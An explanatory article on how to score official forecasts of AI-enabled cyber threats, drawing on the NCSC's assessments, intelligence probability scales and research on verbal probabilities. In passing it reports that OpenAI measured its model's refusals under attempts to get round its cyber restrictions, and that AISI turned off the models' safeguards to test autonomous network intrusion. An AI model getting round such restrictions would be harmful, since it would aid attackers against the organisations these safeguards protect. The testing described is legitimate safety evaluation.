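# Making and scoring official forecasts of AI-enabled threats with the methods of intelligence assessment

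## What official AI threat forecasts are and what it takes to score one

An official AI threat forecast is a published prediction by a government body, or by a company speaking for itself, of how artificial intelligence will change cyber attacks and other kinds of misuse. Most express the probability in words such as "likely", and they often leave open how to judge whether the prediction came true.

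The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber security, published a typical official AI threat forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. The NCSC predicted that over the following two years AI would "almost certainly" raise both the volume and the impact of cyber attacks.

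Those two years ended in January 2026, but it is hard to say what would have shown the sentence to be wrong. Even a clear fall in attacks would not be enough, because the NCSC did not specify whether it meant attempted, successful or reported attacks, and it could reply that attacks would have fallen further without AI. A rise would be just as hard to interpret, since a war, a new ransomware gang or more diligent reporting could each produce one without any help from AI. The NCSC also expected the effect to be uneven, expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of it, and assumed no significant breakthrough in AI during the period. Each of these qualifications is reasonable, but together they leave a sentence that almost any record of the two years would fit.

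People have judged it anyway. In its annual review for the same year, the NCSC (2024) already said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. When the next assessment appeared, *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*, published by the compliance vendor ISMS.online, said that many of the NCSC's predictions had come true. Both judgements may well be correct, but a sceptic could not test either without first deciding what counts as coming true.

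### Who issues the forecasts and who relies on them

Intelligence and cyber agencies issue the most formal forecasts. The NCSC's assessment staff combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, and they take their probability words from an official UK scale that assigns each word a range of percentages. They write to inform policy, and their listed readers range from government and large companies to sole traders. When the second assessment came out in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden presented it to a security conference as a newly declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. Agencies sometimes issue joint forecasts, as in June 2026, when the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a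 summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses that the agencies wanted organisations' leaders, and not only their technical staff, to act on the warning.

AI companies make forecasts about their own products, usually when deciding whether to release one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability when it launched the model in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Such a rating describes the present, but it becomes a forecast when the company uses it to judge what customers might do with the model and how much protection to add. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Security vendors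 also publish predictions for customers and the press, and they sell protection against the threats they predict.

Large amounts of spending depend on these forecasts. The NCSC published its 2026 annual review, with forecasts to 2028, on 3 November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the review also included plans for a £70 million centre to find vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million for the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A month later, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency told organisations to install security fixes on internet-facing systems within hours and warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. Following this advice costs companies money even if the forecasts behind it are wrong.

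Many readers never see the original wording of a forecast. In the November 2026 review, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that, by 2028, a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. The summary of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "likely", and the headline uses "will". Anyone scoring the forecast has to use the agency's own sentence.

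### The three NCSC assessments

The NCSC has now published three assessments of how AI changes the cyber threat, so a reader can follow one agency's view of the subject over almost three years. The second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, builds on the first but covers only cyber intrusion, leaving out topics such as influence operations. It adds a warning that technical surprise is likely. The third, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the horizon to 2028.

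| Published | Horizon in the NCSC's words | Earliest reading of the due date | Latest reading of the due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | "over the next two years", "to 2025" | 1 January 2025 | 24 January 2026 |
| 7 May 2025 | "to 2027", "by 2027" | 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 |
| November 2026 | "to 2028" | 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2028 |

The last two columns differ by about a year in every row. The first assessment alone uses several time frames: two years for the headline judgement, eighteen months for the gains of less capable states, and "before 2025" for the more advanced uses of AI. The NCSC press release for the second assessment used the phrase "the next two years", which points to May 2027, a date in neither column. In early December 2026, a reader who takes "by 2027" to mean before the year begins can start checking within a month, while one who takes it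 to mean before the year ends must wait a year longer. At the current pace of AI development, that extra year could change many of the answers.

The 2028 horizon predates the third assessment. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a June 2026 speech in which the NCSC's chief executive said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale.

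### Why one outcome settles so little

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as when a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. It helps people decide how seriously to take the possibility, even though it may not rain.

Once the date has passed, someone must decide whether the event happened, a step forecasters call resolution. Two friends who bet on snow at Christmas may disagree over whether a few flakes on Christmas Eve count, unless they agreed beforehand on the place, the day and the amount. The NCSC's sentence of January 2024 is hard to resolve, and this problem comes before any question of probability.

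The base rate, or how often events of that kind happen anyway, also matters. A commuter whose train runs late one day in five should start from a 20% chance of delay before considering the weather or a strike. Some cyber forecasts are less impressive when compared with the base rate. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, or between six and seven a month (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can therefore predict at least one such incident next month and will almost always be right.

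Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if it rains on eight of every ten days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 70% of pupils at a school pass the final exam each year, a teacher who gives every pupil a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells parents nothing about their own child. A colleague who gives high chances to the pupils who go on to pass and low chances to those who fail shows discrimination, which is the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination.

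Suppose an agency gives an event an 80% chance and the event does not happen. The agency can fairly answer that it allowed a one-in-five chance of this. The miss is still evidence against the forecast, though far from proof that it was wrong. A rival who had said 30% would have given the non-event a 70% chance, compared with the agency's 20%, so the outcome favours the rival by 3.5 to 1.

Suppose an agency makes twenty forecasts at 80%. If the probabilities are right and the events are independent, about sixteen should happen. Fourteen or fewer will happen in about one set in five, so a count of fourteen is no reason to fault the agency. Ten or fewer will happen in only about one set in 400, so an agency with that record has almost certainly overstated its probabilities. All twenty will happen in only about one set in 87, so a perfect record suggests that the agency was underconfident and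 should have given higher probabilities.

Two complications apply to scoring forecasts of AI threats in particular. First, the NCSC reserves "almost certainly" for chances of roughly 95% or more, so a single clear failure would be strong evidence against such a judgement, if anyone could establish that it had failed. Second, the events are not independent. All the January 2024 judgements rested on the assumption that there would be no AI breakthrough, so several could have failed together if AI had advanced much faster than expected. Twenty forecasts that share an assumption provide less information than twenty forecasts about unrelated things.

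### Capability, use, harm and cause

Even a forecast with a number and a date may be unclear about what it predicts. Warnings about AI tend to conflate what a model can do, what attackers do with it, what harm follows, and how much of that harm AI caused. The same distinctions apply to cars, where top speed, the way people drive, the number of crashes, and the share of crashes caused by speed are separate facts that each need their own records.

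In tests, AI models became much more capable of cyberattacks during 2026. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the designers had planted no way in. An older OpenAI model failed every time. Before April 2026 no publicly released model had finished an easier AISI test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a sharp improvement over the older model, though neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that the network was small and no security staff responded, and that a configuration error gave the models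 a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In a passage quoted by KBY Technologies, it cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The agency nonetheless expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable ability during 2027.

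None of this shows what attackers are doing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued security fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, but that observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, Martin still found no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These reports can all be true, because if attackers switch from older tools to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises while the total stays the same.

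The gap between capability and use affects one of the NCSC's forecasts. In May 2025 the NCSC judged the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027. If "development" means that the technology exists, AISI's result is strong evidence that this has happened or nearly happened. If it means that criminals or states carry out such attacks, a laboratory test provides very little evidence either way.

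Harm has to be assessed separately from whether a forecast came true. The forecast about ransomware and critical infrastructure would come true even if an attack using AI-powered malware failed, because its wording requires an attack but not damage. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, but that figure does not show whether AI played any part.

Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened without AI. In its November account, the NCSC wrote that the attackers' AI tools were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Some of those attackers would presumably have got in without AI, but more slowly, and others would not have tried. A count of incidents does not separate the two groups, so it does not show how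 much AI contributed.

In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" effective use of AI by the attackers. Under that rule, such increases over any two years would confirm the forecast, whatever caused them. Investigators can establish that attackers used AI if they find traces of an AI tool on a compromised network. To learn what the same attackers would have managed without the tool, they would need a comparison, such as similar attackers who lacked it, and the NCSC named none.

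## Turning probability words into numbers

The NCSC used "almost certainly", "highly likely" and "unlikely" in the forecasts quoted so far. To score those forecasts, a reader has to turn the words into percentages, and British and American intelligence agencies publish scales for this. The idea goes back to a misunderstanding in Washington in 1951.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies estimated whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would attack Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recalls that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who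 had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, whose answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had approved the sentence without agreeing on what odds it meant.

The same thing happened with higher stakes ten years later. Friedman, Baker and colleagues report in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

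Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded to the Yugoslavia episode with a chart. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the odds instead and settled on five bands: almost certain (93%, give or take 6 points), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). In a note that applies equally to threat assessments today, Kent told readers that when analysts call an event unlikely, they still mean it has about one chance in four of happening.

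Kent kept the word "possible" for important events to which analysts could not assign odds, and he wanted nobody to modify it. An adjective such as "serious" implies odds without stating them, which is how the Yugoslavia estimate went wrong. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision, and he dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by Wark that appeared alongside Kent's essay, supported his diagnosis. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

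### The American and British scales

The US and the UK now each have an official scale. The American one is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must choose their terms from one of two equivalent sets. The British scale is the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for UK analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its current ranges. In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC said it uses the yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction it makes.

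| PHIA yardstick | Range | ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
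| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British ranges leave a gap of about five percentage points between each word and the next, and the six gaps together take up 30 points of the scale. The gaps matter less in practice than this suggests, because people who forecast in numbers mostly use round ones. In the large forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. Every multiple of five from 5% to 95% has a British word except 50%, so a British analyst who thinks an event exactly as likely as not has no term for it. In the American ranges, by contrast, neighbouring words share a boundary, so a 20% chance could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

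The two scales differ most just below 50%. An American analyst who gives an event a 42% chance must call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate would call it a "realistic possibility". Most readers would find the British version more alarming. "Unlikely" covers 25 points on the American scale and only 10 on the British one. The differences are larger outside intelligence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, whereas an American intelligence analyst may use it for 80%. Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", but the yardstick places it one step lower.

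"Realistic possibility" needs the most care. It breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", and in ordinary English it could describe a chance of 10%. On the yardstick it means a chance of 40% to just under 50%, so an author who uses it thinks the event is slightly less likely to happen than not. The author cannot fairly claim to have predicted the event if it happens, and critics cannot fairly call the warning a false alarm if it doesn't. The NCSC evidently expects the phrase to confuse readers, because its first two assessments introduce the yardstick with the question "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?"

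The British scale is also asymmetric, so the range a reader infers can depend on whether the analyst states the likelihood of an event or of its absence. On the American scale, "likely not to happen" and "unlikely to happen" both give the event a 20–45% chance. On the British scale, the first phrase gives it a 25–45% chance and the second 25–35%.

When the NCSC judged in May 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely", it was giving them about three chances in ten on the yardstick, which is more than a casual reader may assume. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the UK's national risk register, describes how officials also use the yardstick to score the likelihood of malicious risks, including cyber attacks, over two years.

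### Probability and analytic confidence

Official forecasts often include a second kind of rating, analytic confidence, which describes how well founded a judgement is. Two doctors may both put a patient's chance of recovery at 60%, one after studying the patient's scans and blood tests and the other after only speaking to the patient by telephone. The first doctor has much better grounds for the estimate and is less likely to change her mind after the next test.

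UK analysts rate their confidence High, Moderate or Low. According to the UK government, they use an evaluation tool with three categories: the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A short statement then explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. A forecast about AI two years ahead would presumably rate poorly on volatility, however good the agency's sources were.

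ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because some readers will take high confidence as raising the odds. They will read "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is close to "very likely". Under the directive, the analyst should write that an attack is likely, then explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is.

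Even so, confidence levels remain much less well defined than probability words. ODNI lists what confidence may rest on, including logic, the quantity and quality of sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not say how many levels there should be or what an analyst needs to claim one. The British tool is more specific, though its public description gives no threshold between Low and Moderate. Part of the difficulty is that a single rating has to combine different things, so two competent analysts with excellent sources on a fast-changing subject could reasonably disagree about whether their confidence is high. Another part is that a count of hits and misses can expose analysts who misuse "highly likely", but no comparable count exists for "moderate confidence".

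Analysts also substitute confidence for probability. Friedman and colleagues point to the US agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which included a guide to fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had aimed to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader would naturally conclude that the agencies disagreed about how probable this was, although neither phrase officially states a probability.

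The British guidance says that confidence can also explain how susceptible a judgement is to change, which suggests a way to test confidence ratings. If so, judgements made with low confidence should change more from one assessment to the next than those made with high confidence, and an agency with a long series of assessments could check whether they do. The confidence level should not affect the score of a single forecast, because an event that an agency calls "likely" with low confidence still has a stated chance of 55–75%.

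### How readers understand the words

A scale works only if readers apply it, and in experiments most do not. Much of the evidence comes from climate science. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, most of them taken unchanged from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. One group saw only the words, while another had seen the IPCC's table of ranges and could reopen it at any time.

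The table helped very little. The researchers counted a reader as consistent with the IPCC if the reader's lowest and highest values for a term both fell inside the official range. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, 3% of readers without the table met this test and 6% of readers with it. Across the four main terms, the figures were 6% and 13.5%. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

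Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports almost 11,000 responses in total and the same pull towards 50% in every sample. This time some participants saw the range beside the word each time it appeared, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their readings were closer to the official meanings, varied less and separated the terms more clearly. Readings of the terms also became more alike across languages.

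IPCC ranges overlap, which may account for some of the confusion. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, therefore tested the ICD 203 scale, whose ranges overlap only at their boundaries. They showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants saw the probability words alone, with a link to the full table, with a range that appeared when they hovered over the words, or with the range in brackets.

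The researchers measured how much each reader's range overlapped the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%.

| How readers saw the scale | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
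| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on moving the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people who had the link ever clicked on it, and those who did used it for about two of the eight sentences. The NCSC prints its yardstick once, apart from the judgements it applies to, so its format most resembles the linked table that these readers rarely used. The participants were volunteers from the general public, more than half of them Australian, so officials who read intelligence every week might do better. But professional training doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the phrases consistently. Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research in which weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, still varied as much as other people when the context changed.

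A writer also cannot correct for misreading by shifting every word in the same direction. In Wintle's study, as in the climate experiments, readers took the most extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, but they took the milder terms to mean probabilities further from 50%. On average they put "likely" at 73%, against an official midpoint of 67.5%, and "unlikely" at 29%, against 32.5%. They also disagreed more about negative words than about positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

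One possible remedy is to fit the scale to the readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the meanings people already give the words. Budescu reports that they set the boundaries for four climate terms using American answers, then tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40% of readings fell within the new ranges, an improvement on 26% for the IPCC's own, but most still fell outside. In similar work, the team found that intelligence analysts' usage did not match their organisations' scales either, although Wintle and colleagues note that David Mandel, a member of the team, found quite good agreement in another study, of a Canadian intelligence unit.

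The order of a probability word and its number can change how readers interpret a forecast. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first or stood alone, people tended to associate it with outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, as if the event would hardly ever happen. This tendency disappeared when the number came first. An agency that wants readers to take a 30% chance seriously would do better to put the number before the word.

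According to Budescu and colleagues, Patt and Schrag found in 2003 that interpretations of probability words also vary with the severity of the event, and differ between writers and readers. They suspected that this leads the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Wintle and colleagues illustrate the effect of severity by comparing a chance of infection with a chance of death. Official AI threat forecasts cover harms that range from a convincing phishing email to an attack on critical infrastructure. If severity has the same effect there, readers may give one word several values in a single document.

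### What rounding costs

Even a reader who applies the scale perfectly loses information, because the word gives only a range and not the analyst's estimate within it. Suppose an American analyst thinks an event has a 78% chance and writes "likely". A scorer who has only the word will use 67.5%, the middle of the range. If 78% was the right probability, this rounding adds the square of the distance moved, 0.105² or about 0.011, to the expected Brier score. Without rounding, the expected score would be 0.172, so rounding makes it about 6% worse. Suppose another analyst is 98% sure and writes only "we assess that it will happen", from which a reader can infer little more than that the chance is above 50%. The middle of that range is 75%, and using it raises the expected score from about 0.02 to more than 0.07.

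Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in real forecasts. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. The project's 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers computed the forecasts' Brier scores, moved each forecast to the midpoint of the range that a word would cover, and rescored them. The table shows the percentage by which the scores got worse. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

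| Rounded to | All forecasters, mean (median) | Superforecasters, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203's seven ranges | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three ranges, like confidence levels | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two ranges, like "we assess" | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The study argues for numbers, and it found a statistically reliable loss of accuracy with the ICD 203 words in every group. For most forecasters the loss was below 1%, which is small compared with the misreadings in Wintle's experiment. The percentages for superforecasters were very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. ICD 203 also did much better than seven equal ranges because it has narrow ranges at both ends, where good forecasters place many of their estimates and a few points make the most difference. The yardstick also has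 narrow ranges at its ends, so its loss of accuracy is probably similar, but the researchers did not test it.

Expressions on neither scale reduced accuracy the most. Replacing probabilities with confidence levels, as the agencies did in their 2017 assessment, would have reduced the average forecaster's accuracy more than ten times as much as using the ICD 203 words.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about AI warnings. All the participants gave numbers, which the researchers then rounded, so the results leave out any confusion that words would have caused. The forecasts also had an average horizon of only 76 days, whereas the NCSC's have horizons of about two years. Within the tournament, the losses did not depend on short horizons, but no question had a horizon of several years.

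### The case for words

The official British reason for using words is that a figure such as 55% would look too precise, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007, writing that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official and textbook writer whom Friedman and colleagues quote, asked how a 6-in-10 chance differed from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond the analyst's greater conviction.

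Lowenthal has a point, at least for ordinary forecasters. Friedman and colleagues worked out how many levels the tournament forecasts on each question could be divided into before more levels stopped detectably improving accuracy. The average was about six levels, each some 16 percentage points wide, too coarse to separate 60% from 70%. Superforecasters averaged about eleven, just enough to make that distinction. The method is conservative and may understate what people can do, but its results don't support a scale of 101 percentages for everyone.

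The range is still worth including. "Highly likely (80–90%)" is no more precise than the yardstick's own definition of "highly likely", and it saves readers from having to look the phrase up. Budescu recommends always printing the range beside the word and letting authors narrow it when their evidence allows.

Some defenders of probability words argue that numbers encourage overconfidence. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, confirms that people tend to be overconfident in their intuitive probabilities. If forecasts are overconfident, rounding should improve them by making the extreme ones less extreme. But when Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme estimates of the tournament's ordinary forecasters to seven equal ranges, the median score improved by only 0.5%, and the mean got worse by 3.4%.

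Another argument for words is that most people find them more natural than numbers. Kent conceded that an agency probably has as many "poets" among its readers as among its writers, and that these readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully an analyst expresses it. Words can also accommodate disagreement between experts who would never settle on one figure. A word accompanied by its numerical range can do this too, and it gives the other readers the numbers they need.

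Analysts' resistance to numbers seems to fade with practice. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages as early as 1976. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers after its probability words, in the form "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts at first worried readers would think the figures had been calculated scientifically, but later got used to them. The director of the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements and made the uncertainty more transparent. Kent suspected that writers were also vague to avoid responsibility for being wrong.

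### From a published sentence to a number

Anyone scoring a published forecast has to work with the agency's wording. The following steps make the conversion from words to numbers repeatable.

1. Find the original sentence and the scale that its issuer used at the time. A scale printed in the document takes priority over a later version. If several countries issue a joint statement without naming a scale, record the range from each.
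2. Identify the probability word and the part of the sentence it governs. Kent gives the example of an event that is "almost certain" to occur in a river delta, "perhaps in Saigon itself". The high probability applies to the delta, and the city has none. In phrases such as "we believe it is likely", use only "likely". Treating both parts as 75% chances and multiplying them would give 56%, which no analyst intends.
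3. Take the official range. If the forecast is that something will not happen, subtract both ends from 100% to get the range for the event.
4. Use the midpoint as the single number for scoring. If the analyst's estimate could equally well lie anywhere in the range, the midpoint is its expected value.
5. Record the range beside the midpoint, so that a later scorer can check whether the verdict changes at either end, a question that returns with the Brier scoring of ranges.
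6. If the word is on no scale, write "no stated probability" and leave the number blank.

Applied to four statements by the NCSC or its chief executive, Richard Horne, the steps give these results.

| Statement | Wording | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks (January 2024) | "almost certainly" | 95% to below 100% | 97.5% |
| Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks (May 2025) | "unlikely" | 25–35% | 30% |
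| Ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involving AI-powered malware by 2028 (November 2026) | "highly likely" | 80–90% | 85% |
| Unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents (Horne, November 2026) | "real prospect" | none | none |

The third forecast shows the risk of scoring from press reports. Scoring the "likely" in the ABC News summary would lower the midpoint from 85% to 65%, and the "will" in the headline is not on the yardstick. The fourth forecast comes from a speech that Martin reported, and turning its phrase "real prospect" into a number would mean guessing what Horne meant. A scorer might record 45% because the phrase resembles "realistic possibility", but a hostile scorer could just as easily guess 80%.

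*Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined the use of 50 words in the key judgements of US estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", with more than 700 uses. Many writers use "will" for things they merely expect, so scoring it as 100% would give the maximum penalty to each such forecast that failed. It is safer to list sentences that use "will" separately and report how many there were.

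"Could", "may" and "might" rule out almost nothing. Kent treated all three as synonyms for "possible", and noted that "could" sometimes means only that someone has the capability. A sentence saying that criminals could use AI to write malware may therefore be true even if none of them ever does. "Set to" and "poised to" suggest a high probability without specifying it. Readers can reasonably ask what probability is meant, since under PHIA's standards UK analysts should state and explain the meaning of any probability language that is not on the yardstick.

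## Deciding whether a warning can be scored

Once a scorer has turned "almost certainly" into 97.5%, someone still has to decide whether the event happened. Many official warnings describe the event too vaguely for anyone to decide this, no matter how much evidence is available. A scorer should check whether the wording is precise enough before looking at the evidence, because anyone who already knows the outcome will be tempted to interpret the warning to fit it.

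### Six questions

A forecast is scorable if its text answers these six questions.

1. Is it about the future?
2. What exactly is the event?
3. What threshold counts?
4. By what date?
5. Who or what source decides?
6. What probability does the forecaster give?

People who write questions for forecasting contests routinely include most of the details needed to score a forecast. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI to write such questions. One was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related people or entities to its sanctions list, under two named executive orders, between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The question specifies the event, the threshold, the dates and the document that settles it, so a forecaster only has to add a probability.

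The question about the future is needed because threat assessments also describe the present. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, would score those descriptions too. In 2007, for example, US agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, a claim about the past that was still uncertain. Such judgements need to be counted separately from forecasts, because knowing what attackers are doing now is a different skill from predicting what they will do.

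Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate the value of a specific date with a forecast that the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, will likely lose power. If the analyst writes "soon" and Assad goes into exile two years later, reasonable people could disagree about whether the forecast came true. Writing "by 31 December 2015" instead would prevent that disagreement.

The deciding source matters even when everyone can see roughly what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about a North Korean missile test, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department refused to comment on national security grounds, so the exchange had no confirmation on which to settle the contract. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve 100 of their questions by hand, and the expert had to annul three because their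 data sources had failed. A US government shutdown stopped one set of figures, and the sources for the other two never published the figures required.

When a forecast doesn't state a probability, people who supply one tend to use their own opinion. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) re-examines a study in which readers estimated the probabilities implied by intelligence reports. The readers' estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts.

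Official standards already cover part of this test. In ICD 203, ODNI tells US analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and notes that clear meaning makes it possible to assess accuracy. The British standards, which PHIA published in March 2025, go further by requiring judgements to be falsifiable, "as opposed to tautological or truistic", and to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the standards apply to everyone in the government's intelligence analysis profession who does all-source assessment. In these standards, neither ODNI nor PHIA asks for a threshold or a deciding source.

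### Whether two people would agree

An answer that seems definite to its author can still be open to dispute, so the last step is to have two people resolve the forecast separately. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues did this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) for 237 forecasts in 14 documents from US intelligence and two private publishers, Stratfor and Jane's. They described each event in the past tense and removed any sign of whether the forecast's author had expected it. Raters then researched the events independently. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time.

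This result is weaker than it sounds. About 61% of the events the team could settle had happened, and two raters who randomly guessed "happened" at that rate would agree 53% of the time.

In one of the team's examples, a 2007 US estimate on Iraq described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers took this to imply a 70%, 50% and 30% chance that Turkey would do so. One rater later decided that Turkey had eliminated the haven, and another decided that it had not. The estimate also predicted that outsiders would probably not be a "major driver" of violence, and one of the two raters could not say whether they had been.

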